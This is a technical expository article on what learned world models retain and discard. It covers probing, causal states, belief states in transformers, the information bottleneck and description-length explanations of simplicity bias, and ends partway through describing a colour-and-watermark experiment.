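# What World Models Retain and Discard: Simplicity and Compression Biases in Trained Models

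## Learned world models and what it means to keep a detail

A world model is a learned system whose internal state represents an external world and can be used to predict how that world changes. That world may be a physical scene, a board game, a set of web pages or the situation a text describes. The idea predates machine learning. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry small working models of their surroundings, in which they can try out an action before taking it. Today's world models are neural networks that engineers train on video, robot recordings, game play or text, and use to plan movements, generate video or give an agent a place to practise.

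Every world model leaves out some details. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as compressing the state transitions of the physical world under finite computing resources, which makes loss part of the definition. The team also concedes that researchers have not agreed on what the term means. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) makes a similar point using the ordinary sense of "model". A model of the atmosphere captures what matters for the weather forecast and leaves out the rest. Trained networks therefore differ in which details they retain, and the answer for each network also depends on what "retain" means.

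### Encoder, latent state and dynamics model

The standard description starts with an agent that sees its world only in part. At time t the world is in a state s_t, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation o_t, such as a camera frame, and takes an action a_t. Its history h_t is everything it has observed and done so far: o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, and so on up to o_t. A world model adds two learned parts:

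z_t = encoder(h_t)

z_{t+1} ≈ dynamics(z_t, a_t)

The encoder condenses the history into a latent state z_t, which is a vector or a set of tokens. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, often as a probability distribution p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Feeding each prediction back in with another action gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted states that needs no new observations. Many systems also have a decoder that turns latent states back into images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) treats the decoder as a design choice, since some latent states only need to support planning.

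Zhu stresses the difference between the environment's state, s_t, and the latent state, z_t, which the encoder builds from the history. The two need not match one to one. If the encoder gives two different situations the same latent state, nothing downstream can distinguish them. When the history leaves the true state uncertain, a good latent state may approximate the probabilities of the possible states (a "belief state").

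Suppose a ball in a video is at pixel 10 in one frame and pixel 14 in the next. The two frames together give a velocity of 4 pixels per frame, but the first frame alone is compatible with any velocity. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) makes the general argument that the physical state is enough to predict what comes next but a single image is not, and that a model can get velocity only from context over time. An encoder that receives only one frame has therefore lost the velocity before training has any effect on which details it keeps.

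### Explicit and implicit world models

Oh calls a world model explicit if it contains a transition function that one can query to simulate the future, and implicit if the predictive structure is part of a network's representations or policy, with no separate function to run. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead reserves "explicit" for hand-written simulators and calls all learned models implicit. Oh's usage is more helpful for comparing learned systems.

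Agents that plan in a latent space are the clearest example of explicit learned world models. In David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 system, one network compresses each frame into a small code, a recurrent network predicts the next code, and a small controller picks the actions. The encoder processes each frame separately, so the code cannot include a moving ball's velocity, which must be stored in the recurrent network's memory instead. The later Dreamer agents feed the recurrent network's memory into the encoder along with the current frame, so the latent state itself can represent motion.

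Video predictors are also explicit world models, though they predict observations directly. Many train on footage with no record of actions, and Zhu notes that such a model averages over whatever behaviour the footage contains. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, uses a narrower definition of a world model. Kim requires a latent state to summarise more than the current observation, evolve in a way that constrains the future and, where an agent acts, reflect the consequences of its actions. This definition excludes a model that generates plausible frames but has no stable internal state.

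The best-known implicit case is Othello-GPT, a small language model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained it to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, but the researchers found evidence that its activations tracked the board position. In some situations, they could change its moves by editing that internal representation of the board.

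There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents have implicit world models even when nobody builds one in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a diverse enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to those that randomise, although the model extracted from randomised agents is less accurate. The guarantee depends on the breadth of the goals, so an agent with narrow goals could lack most of the model.

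### Three meanings of "the model keeps X"

Someone who claims that a video model keeps a ball's velocity may mean that the velocity can be decoded from the model, that the model uses it, or that it guides what the model learns next.

Decodability is the easiest to test. A probe is a small separate model that reads a chosen quantity out of a frozen latent state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. The researcher runs many clips with known velocities through the network, trains the probe to predict velocity from the latent states, and scores it on clips that weren't used to train it.

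A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a comparison with random labels, which the network cannot represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 90% on the ball's direction and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence that the network represents the direction.

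Weak probes can also mislead, by missing details that a model has kept. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested the V-JEPA family of video encoders on a physics benchmark called MVP. With the same encoders, linear probes scored about 43–48%, small neural networks 72–88%, and probes that could compare moments in time above 93%. A failure to decode a detail therefore shows only that the kind of probe used could not decode it.

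Testing whether a model uses the velocity requires changing it inside the latent state and watching the output. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this with a simulation of two colliding discs and a recurrent model whose hidden state has 192 numbers. They computed a patch meant to change one velocity component by a requested amount, confined it to four directions in the hidden space, added it once, and ran the model for twelve steps with no further observations. The rollout followed the altered course. The model had trained on trajectories with such altered velocities, which probably made the edit easier. Similar edits to position failed the controls for specificity.

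A model can ignore a detail that probes decode accurately from its activations, and can use one that they decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects and then transplanted activations between images. In the last layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same patches, but transplanting their activations changed the answer.

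The remaining meaning of keeping a detail concerns whether the detail guides how a model learns new tasks. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to choose certain kinds of function when the data fit several. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a model which has truly learned a world should extrapolate from a few examples according to that world's state. If a network learns from twenty clips of balls labelled "fast" or "slow", and all the fast balls but none of the slow ones are red, a rule about speed and a rule about colour fit equally well. The network's answer for a slow red ball shows which rule it has learned. Vafa and colleagues run many small synthetic tasks of this sort and check whether inputs that share a state get the same predictions and inputs that differ in state generally get different ones. Ordinary probes can show that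 speed and colour are both readable from a latent state, but not which of them will guide learning on a new task.

A probe could decode velocity from coordinates that the model's later layers ignore. Velocity could also shape every predicted frame but still be used less than colour on a new task, or it could drive the predictions in a tangled form that a linear probe fails to find. Real video models come close to some of these cases. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) made clips of a single rolling ball and probed two families of video encoder. The probes could read speed from the early layers and direction from about a third of the way through. Shifting the latent state along one probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from its target, and only a coordinated shift along all the probes' axes brought the error under half a degree.

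Joseph and colleagues also compared the part of the latent space that carries motion with the part that separates physically possible videos from impossible ones. A physics engine would compute velocity once and reuse it. In these encoders, only 7–13% of the subspace that separates possible from impossible videos projected onto direction, and under 3% onto speed. This is evidence against reuse, but it isn't decisive, because some of those judgments can be made without velocity. A ball that vanishes or a cube that turns into a cone is impossible at any velocity. Other models lose part of the velocity information earlier, and control agents that learn from pixels tend to represent velocity less accurately than position.

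### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn decodability and use into testable conditions. Let W be the world and α the observation function (the camera) that turns W into inputs X. The network f maps X to outputs Y, and one can cut it at some layer into f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with the latent space Z in between. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, here just the ball's velocity. The function φ₁ maps W to the true velocity, and g is a probe from Z to M. Then Z contains the world model M if

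φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In words, filming the scene, running the first half of the network and applying the probe gives the same velocity as measuring it directly. In practice the equality need only hold approximately. Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, because an unrestricted g could compute the velocity by itself.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function computes M directly from the raw input. Very simple inputs can fail this condition. For example, a ball might be a single pixel of brightness 1 on a black strip of five pixels. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its position and adding the results gives 2 when the ball is at pixel 2 and 4 when it is at pixel 4. If the ball moves between those pixels in consecutive frames, subtracting the first sum from the second gives its velocity, 2 pixels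 per frame. Velocity is therefore a linear function of the input, and finding it with a linear probe inside a network trained on such strips is no evidence about what the network has learned. This calculation no longer works when scenes are cluttered or the lighting changes.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function computes M from the output. A network trained to report velocity fails this test. A network trained to draw the next frame can pass, because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity.

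The "causal" condition requires that M predict some varying aspect of the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero produced negative text, and fixing it at one produced positive text. This world model is causal but incomplete, because the neuron does not determine which character comes next.

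The definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. It also depends on a model's internals, regardless of accuracy. A lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but Li and colleagues would deny that it has a model of the game. By the same standard, an engineered system like Ha and Schmidhuber's need not contain a world model for any given M. Vafa and colleagues instead judge a model by its behaviour on new tasks because, they argue, internal mechanisms are hard to read and may not reflect how the model behaves on new data. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

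### Bits, and what a detail is worth to a predictor

Information theory provides a common unit for measuring details. If you blindly take one coin from a drawer holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin and flip it once, the probability of heads is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so heads here carries about 0.42 bits and tails carries 2. Entropy is the average of these values weighted by probability, which here is ¾ × 0.42 + ¼ × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits. It measures how uncertain the flip is for someone who knows the set-up but not which coin came out.

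Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode each outcome using a predictor's probabilities, which may be wrong. Someone who assumes the biased coin is fair gives each side probability ½ and needs 1 bit per flip, 0.19 more than necessary. Language models are trained to reduce this quantity for the next token.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another. The flip has an entropy of 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 bits if it is two-headed, for an average of 0.5 bits. Knowing which coin it is therefore lowers the entropy from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.5, a reduction of 0.31 bits. The coin's identity stands for a hidden state of the world, and this reduction is how much knowing that state helps predict the flip. Whether the gain justifies keeping the detail depends on description length, which is the number of bits needed to state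 a model plus the number needed to state the data using that model.

### What decides which details survive

A network may retain only a few hidden details even when several would each save some bits. This is partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions among those that fit the data. In the clips of red and fast balls, colour is visible in one frame but judging speed takes two, so a network with this bias would probably rely on colour.

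Four factors affect what a model retains. The first is the prediction target, which determines which differences between world states affect the training loss. The second is how many bits a detail takes to represent compared with how many it saves in prediction. The third is the order in which the network learns features, because learning one early can remove the training pressure to learn another later. The fourth is capacity, which limits how many details fit in the latent state and the weights, so keeping one leaves less room for others.

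## How prediction decides which distinctions matter

The theory of optimal prediction defines exactly what a model can discard for a given prediction target. In this theory, an ideal observer with unlimited data and computing power can treat two pasts as the same, without making any forecast worse, if and only if both give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. How much the observer can discard therefore depends on how far ahead it forecasts.

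### A walker on five positions

A walker moves along a strip of positions numbered 1 to 5. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right. Moves off the end are illegal, and all legal moves are equally likely. The observer reads a transcript that opens with the starting position, which is equally likely to be any of the five, and then lists the moves. Counting the moves gives the current position, which sets the probabilities for the next move:

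| Position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2, 3 or 4 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 5 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Three classes are enough to predict one move ahead: position 1, position 5 and everything in between. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, and treating them as one state for that reason is an example of next-token coarsening. Researchers have tested trained models for it on lattices like this one and on Othello, where different boards can allow the same moves.

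A forecast of two moves separates all five positions. From position 2, "left, left" has probability 0, because the first move brings the walker to the end of the strip. From 3 or 4, it has probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. "Right, right" is impossible from 4 but has probability 1/9 from 3. Longer forecasts make no further distinctions, because the current position fixes the probabilities for the rest of the walk. The observer can therefore forget how the walker reached its position. A walker that started at 2 and went right has the same probabilities for its future moves as one that started at 5 and went left, stayed, and went left again, because both are now at position 3.

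### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young turned this idea into a definition in 1989. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, they drew on a method from automata theory for finding the smallest machine that can produce a given set of sequences. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

P(future | past A) = P(future | past B)

for every possible future of every length. Despite the name, the definition uses only the probabilities of observations. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe how to construct the states in stages. One first groups pasts that agree on the next observation, then splits the groups using the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. For the walker, the splitting ends at two.

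Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that causal states are the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive information. No summary can predict better than the full past. A causal state predicts as well as the full past because all the pasts it groups together give the same probabilities for the future.

No smaller summary predicts as well as the causal states. If a summary put pasts from two different causal states in one class, its forecast for that class would be an average of two different distributions. The entropy of that average is higher than the average entropy of the two distributions, so the forecast would be worse. Each class of an equally good summary must therefore lie inside a single causal state, though the summary can divide a causal state into several classes. If it needs no more bits than the causal states, its classes are the same as the causal states, apart from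 pasts that have probability zero.

This result applies to forecasts of every length. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (2000) notes that a shorter horizon may allow a smaller summary, made up of what it calls truncated causal states. The walker's three classes are an example. The proofs assume discrete observations, probabilities that stay constant over time and an observer who knows those probabilities exactly. A network is trained on only a finite sample, so the theory describes a target for learning but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

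### Belief states

If the transcript omits the starting position, the observer has to work with a belief state, the probabilities of the possible hidden states given everything observed so far, and update it by Bayes' rule. For each token x, let T^(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the next belief is

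b′ = b T^(x) / (b T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The top of the fraction weights each possible transition by the probability of its starting state and by how well it fits the token. The bottom is the total probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the walker is equally likely to start anywhere and the first move is left. The walker could have started at 2, 3 or 4, each with weight ⅕ × ⅓ = 1/15, or at 5, with weight ⅕ × ½ = 1/10. These weights add up to 3/10. Dividing each weight by that total gives a probability of 2/9 for each of positions 1, 2 and 3, and 1/3 for position 4. The walker can't now be at position 5. After four lefts in a row, the walker must be at position 1.

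A belief state always holds enough information for prediction, but it can also hold information that prediction doesn't need. Suppose the transcript also opened with the colour of the walker's shirt, which never affects a move and never comes up again. If the hidden state includes colour, pasts that differ only in the shirt have different belief states. They still have the same causal state, because the colour doesn't change any forecast. Unlike causal states, which depend only on what the observer sees, belief states also depend on how one describes the hidden world.

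### Trading memory for prediction

Causal states preserve every distinction that helps prediction, however slightly. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, posed a problem that allows a summary to sacrifice some prediction to save memory. Let X be the input, here the past, let Y be the target, here the future, and let Z be the summary. One chooses the rule that assigns inputs to summaries so as to minimise

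I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The term I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the past and the summary, which measures how many bits the summary retains about the past. The term I(Y;Z) measures how many bits the summary provides about the target. The objective penalizes the first and rewards the second, and β sets how many bits of memory one bit of prediction can offset. At β = 0, only the memory penalty remains, so every past goes into one class. Raising β makes finer distinctions worthwhile.

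For the walker at the start of a transcript, with all five positions equally likely, the quantities in bits are:

| Summary | Memory | Information about the next move | Information about the next two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three classes | 1.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Five classes | 2.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The two extra classes add 0.95 bits to the representation. When the target is one move, they provide no information about it. When the target is two moves, they provide about 0.06 bits, so five classes score better than three only if β is above about 16. A distinction needed for perfect prediction can therefore add very little predictive information.

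Tishby and colleagues' solution also measures how much predictive information is lost by merging pasts into a class. The loss from assigning a past to a class depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the future probabilities given that past and those given the class. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the future using the class's probabilities instead of the past's. It is zero if the two distributions match, so pasts with the same future probabilities can be merged without losing predictive information.

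The choice of Y, the variable to be predicted, determines which details are relevant. In their example of recorded speech, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so a summary for predicting the words can discard most of the recording. If the target is the speaker's identity, the summary has to keep features of the voice that a transcript omits.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the information bottleneck to the theory of causal states. As β approaches infinity, the best summary of an input for predicting an output becomes the causal states. At a finite β, the bottleneck loses 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of memory it saves. They caution that the choice of β is ad hoc, and that causal states suit a researcher who wants the structure of a process rather than a compact code. Researchers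 have since measured the trade-off between memory and prediction in language models.

### Carrying a distinction forward or recomputing it

Language models train on next-token loss, which might seem to permit the three-class summary. Whether it does depends on the architecture.

A recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the latest token, and has no other access to the past. Suppose it merges positions 2, 3 and 4. It still forecasts the next move perfectly. But if the walker then goes left, it could be at 1, 2 or 3, and the network's state doesn't show whether another left is legal, so the loss rises one step after the merger. Causal states avoid this problem, because the current causal state and the next observation always determine the next causal state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues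 (2024) conclude from this theory that, in general, a recurrent network that predicts each next token as well as possible must hold everything about the past that would help predict the entire future.

A transformer has more freedom than a recurrent network because attention gives each token direct access to activations at earlier tokens. It can recount the walker's lefts and rights at every step and pass only the resulting class to its output. If a story puts a key in a blue drawer and returns to the drawer 200 words later, a recurrent network has to carry the colour through all 200 words, while a transformer can leave it in the activations at the first mention and retrieve it when needed.

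*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) therefore argues that next-token training does not guarantee a compact summary in a transformer's final layer. (The paper uses "belief state" more broadly, for any vector sufficient to predict the future.) It proves that the hidden state is such a summary if it predicts the next token and, together with that token, also predicts the next hidden state. One can then read the next-token probabilities from the current hidden state, draw a token, compute the next hidden state and repeat until the end of the sequence. The first hidden state must therefore already contain everything this procedure needs.

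Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask what next-token loss guarantees about longer stretches of generated text. They consider a distinguisher, a small network that classifies the k tokens after a real opening as either real text or the model's continuation. If the distinguisher has an advantage of ε, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags reduces the model's average next-token loss by at least ε²/4k. A somewhat larger recurrent network can represent this improved model. So once a modest increase in size no longer reduces the minimum loss by that much, no distinguisher of the given size can have an advantage above ε.

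For an advantage of 0.1 over ten tokens, the threshold is only about 0.0004 bits per token, so a real training run could stop well before it learned a pattern that a reader would notice. Cao and Vempala assume that training finds the lowest loss available at each size. Their bound on the network's size is polynomial in k, but their bound on its running time grows exponentially. Their theorem concerns the text a model generates and does not establish how its internal states represent the world.

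Computation also limits what a model can predict. A program can easily write true sentences of the form "The prime factors of N are ..." by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor N to finish the sentence. N fully determines its factors, but a network with limited computation may be unable to find them.

### Belief states inside trained transformers

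Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers. They give the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. An observer who has seen nothing considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. So does an observer who has just seen 0 and then 1, since the random digit must come next. But the second observer also knows that the digit after it will be 0. Next-token probabilities alone would therefore not distinguish an observer who knows nothing about the hidden state from one who knows it exactly.

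The team trained four-layer transformers, with 64 numbers per token in each layer, on sequences from processes whose hidden states they knew. For every possible input, they computed the ideal belief state, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to that belief. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the ideal beliefs form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from the final layer's activations. It still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

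Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between these states in the transformer (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%, so the model had retained distinctions that did not affect the next token.

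No single layer represented the full set of beliefs, so the researchers had to combine the activations from every layer to recover all of these distinctions. The final layer, which has to produce only the next-token probabilities, had lost some of them. A probe of that layer alone would have suggested that the transformer discards these distinctions, even though earlier layers compute them.

Shai and colleagues showed that a linear map can read beliefs from the model's representations, but they did not test whether the model uses these representations to perform Bayesian updates. A transformer can also predict well without linearly readable beliefs, since someone has built one by hand that solves the two-random-bits task without them. The evidence that gradient descent learns a linear representation is empirical and comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

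### How attention builds a belief

The Bayesian update is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. Attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3 sequences. Its attention computes approximately

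π + Σ [P(state now | token n steps back) − π]

where π is the belief before any token arrives and the sum runs over all tokens so far. Each token contributes a correction as if it were the only evidence. The result is a fractal, but a different one from the ideal beliefs. The feedforward part of the layer then bends it into approximately the right shape.

The hidden process determines how quickly older tokens lose weight. If the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability x at each step, the attention weight on a token n steps back is roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55, so a token three steps back has about a sixth of the weight it would have without decay.

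If x is above ⅓, each of the other two states is more likely at the next step than the current one. Evidence for a state now is then evidence against it one step later, so the correction has to change sign with each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a transformer with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse. Adding a second head, whose contributions pointed in the opposite direction, fixed the problem. What the model retained therefore depended on its architecture as well as on the prediction target. Piotrowski and colleagues' formula matches the activations closely only when tokens are moderately informative about the hidden state. They also studied only a single layer and one family of processes.

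### Separate beliefs about separate things

A belief over a realistic world would need far more numbers than a network can store. Two walkers on separate five-position strips have 25 joint positions, and a belief over them takes 24 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. Tracking each walker separately takes only 4 + 4 = 8 numbers. This loses no information as long as each observation updates the belief about each walker independently.

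Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five small processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so the tokens didn't reveal their five parts. A joint belief would have needed 242 dimensions, and separate beliefs only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the beliefs about different processes occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions also favored separate beliefs.

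The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. If a token looks implausible for one process, it is more likely to be noise, so an observer should also trust it less as evidence about the other four. Five separate beliefs cannot represent that connection, so keeping them separate makes predictions worse. The transformers' representations nevertheless collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, at every noise level. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Early in training, these models discarded information that would have improved their predictions and that they had the capacity to hold. Shai and colleagues found a similar tendency in recurrent networks, though it was less clear-cut in some of the larger ones.

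### Hidden variables in ordinary text

All of these experiments used artificial sequences. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses a more realistic test with a known answer. While the small language model Gemma 2 2B wrote text, Jerpelea added one of eight fixed directions to its activations at each token. The choice of direction was the hidden state, which had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

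A linear probe of the new model identified the hidden state at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities. The probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising which direction was active, and only a small part from learning the ring. Each token carried about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the hidden state, so tracking it more closely would have improved the model's predictions only slightly.

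Pretrained language models also represent some uncertain quantities in forms that a linear map fits poorly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that when such models infer the mean and spread of a distribution from a prompt, the corresponding activations lie on smooth curved surfaces. Editing the activations along the surface changed the inferred values more cleanly than editing them in a straight line, which is some evidence that the models use these surfaces.

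Nobody can compute the ideal belief about the hidden variables of everyday language, such as the type of discourse or the grammatical role of a word, so there is no standard to compare a model's representations with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves open whether language models hold belief states about these variables, and warns of a false positive. Several features that each cover a different range of one contextual variable can together form what looks like a triangle of beliefs, even though the model represents no mixture of possibilities. In that case, the best single feature predicts as well as the position in the triangle.

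## When a detail is worth the bits it costs

A detail that improves a model's predictions may still not be worth learning, because the model must also store whatever it needs to use the detail. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and the data with its help. The model is described only once, but better predictions save bits on every example, so a detail that takes many bits to store is worth learning only when there are enough examples.

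### Two-part codes and the crossover

Suppose Alice has N images with labels, and Bob has the same images without the labels. In a two-part code, Alice sends Bob a model and then sends the labels, encoded with that model's probabilities. On average,

total cost = L(model) + N × D(model) + N × H

L(model) is the number of bits used to describe the model. H is the entropy of a label given its image, which is noise that no model can predict. D(model) is the number of extra bits per example caused by errors in the model's probabilities (a Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a given dataset, N × H is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models.

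A simple model and a complex model cost the same when

L_simple + N × D_simple = L_complex + N × D_complex

and solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose two models predict whether a pushed block will slide off a table. The simple one uses only the speed of the push, takes 200 bits to state, and has an excess loss of 0.10 bits per example. The complex one also estimates friction from the table's texture, takes 5,000 bits, and has an excess loss of 0.02 bits per example. The crossover, above which the complex model gives the shorter total description, is at 4,800 / 0.08 = 60,000 examples.

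| Examples | Simple model, total bits | Complex model, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| 60,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 7,000 |

Rare details need far more data to be worth encoding. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a rule saving Δ bits on a share π of the inputs saves only about π × Δ bits per example overall. If texture mattered for one push in a thousand and saved a whole bit each time, the average saving would be 0.001 bits per example, and the total saving would match the extra 4,800 bits only after 4.8 million examples. A model might then lack the detail even though it had room for it and the detail decided the outcome whenever it came up. If a detail saves no bits, encoding it is not worthwhile with any amount of data.

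When two features predict equally well, the denominator is zero and the feature that takes fewer bits to encode is preferred at every dataset size. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes older experiments consistent with this, in which image networks given two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that a linear probe could decode more easily before training. Some networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label even when a nonlinearly related one was more predictive.

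### Reading a model's length from its learning curve

Applying the formula to a neural network requires a value for L(model), and the number of weights gives a poor one. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared description lengths for MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 199,000 bits. Sending the weights of an accurate network at 32 bits each takes over 8.6 million bits, and the best compressed weights they cite still take over 400,000. By that count, no accurate network would save bits.

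Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, its starting weights and a training procedure, including any random choices. Alice sends a few labels in a plain code, and both train identical networks on them. Alice then encodes the next batch with the network's predictions, Bob decodes it with the same predictions, and both retrain on everything sent so far. By the end Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. Blier and Ollivier's best code of this kind took 4,100 bits for the MNIST labels, about 2% of the plain code's length, with a network that classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

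The early labels cost more than they would have cost with the final network, and the sum of these extra costs serves as an estimate of the model's length:

L(model) ≈ Σ (loss on example i after training on the earlier examples − final loss on example i)

On a graph of loss against number of examples, the area between the learning curve and its final level measures how simple a feature is for a network to learn. Suppose a network that learns to use colour has a loss of 1 bit for the first 50 examples and 0.2 bits after that. The area is 0.8 × 50 = 40 bits. Another network learns to use shape, and its loss is 1 bit for 1,000 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 2,000 and 0.2 bits after that. Its area is 800 + 600 = 1,400 bits. The two networks end up predicting equally well, but colour is the simpler feature in the sense that it was learned from fewer examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi,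 Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area as a quick estimate of how much structure a network extracts from its data.

The estimate depends on which examples set the final loss. Donoway and colleagues use the loss on new examples. This makes the expected area zero for random labels, because a network can memorise them without getting better at predicting new ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the final network's loss on the training labels, so their measure also counts the bits the network has memorised.

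Yang and colleagues also point out that Alice's message encodes labels and no weights, so calling part of it "the model" was only a heuristic. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected area is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, so the area can overstate a model's length. In their image experiments, the area correlated above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on their training images.

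Poor early predictions can increase the area. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one of Blier and Ollivier's large networks was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the plain code after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used at the start. A different learning rate or stopping rule would also have changed the area, so Donoway and colleagues treat this kind of length as a property of the data and the training procedure together.

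### Colour, shape and watermarks

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparing description lengths predicts which features a trained network uses. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below 5, or as 5 and above. Each image came from one of two "environments". In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

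Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of K random patterns, so a network had to memorise 2K patterns to identify the environment from the watermark.

The team set up two scenarios:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images from each environment | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
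| Watermarks | None | 50 patterns per environment |
| Simpler feature | Colour, right for 75% of images | Shape, right for 85% |
| More complex alternative | Shape, right for all images | Watermark and colour together, right for all images |

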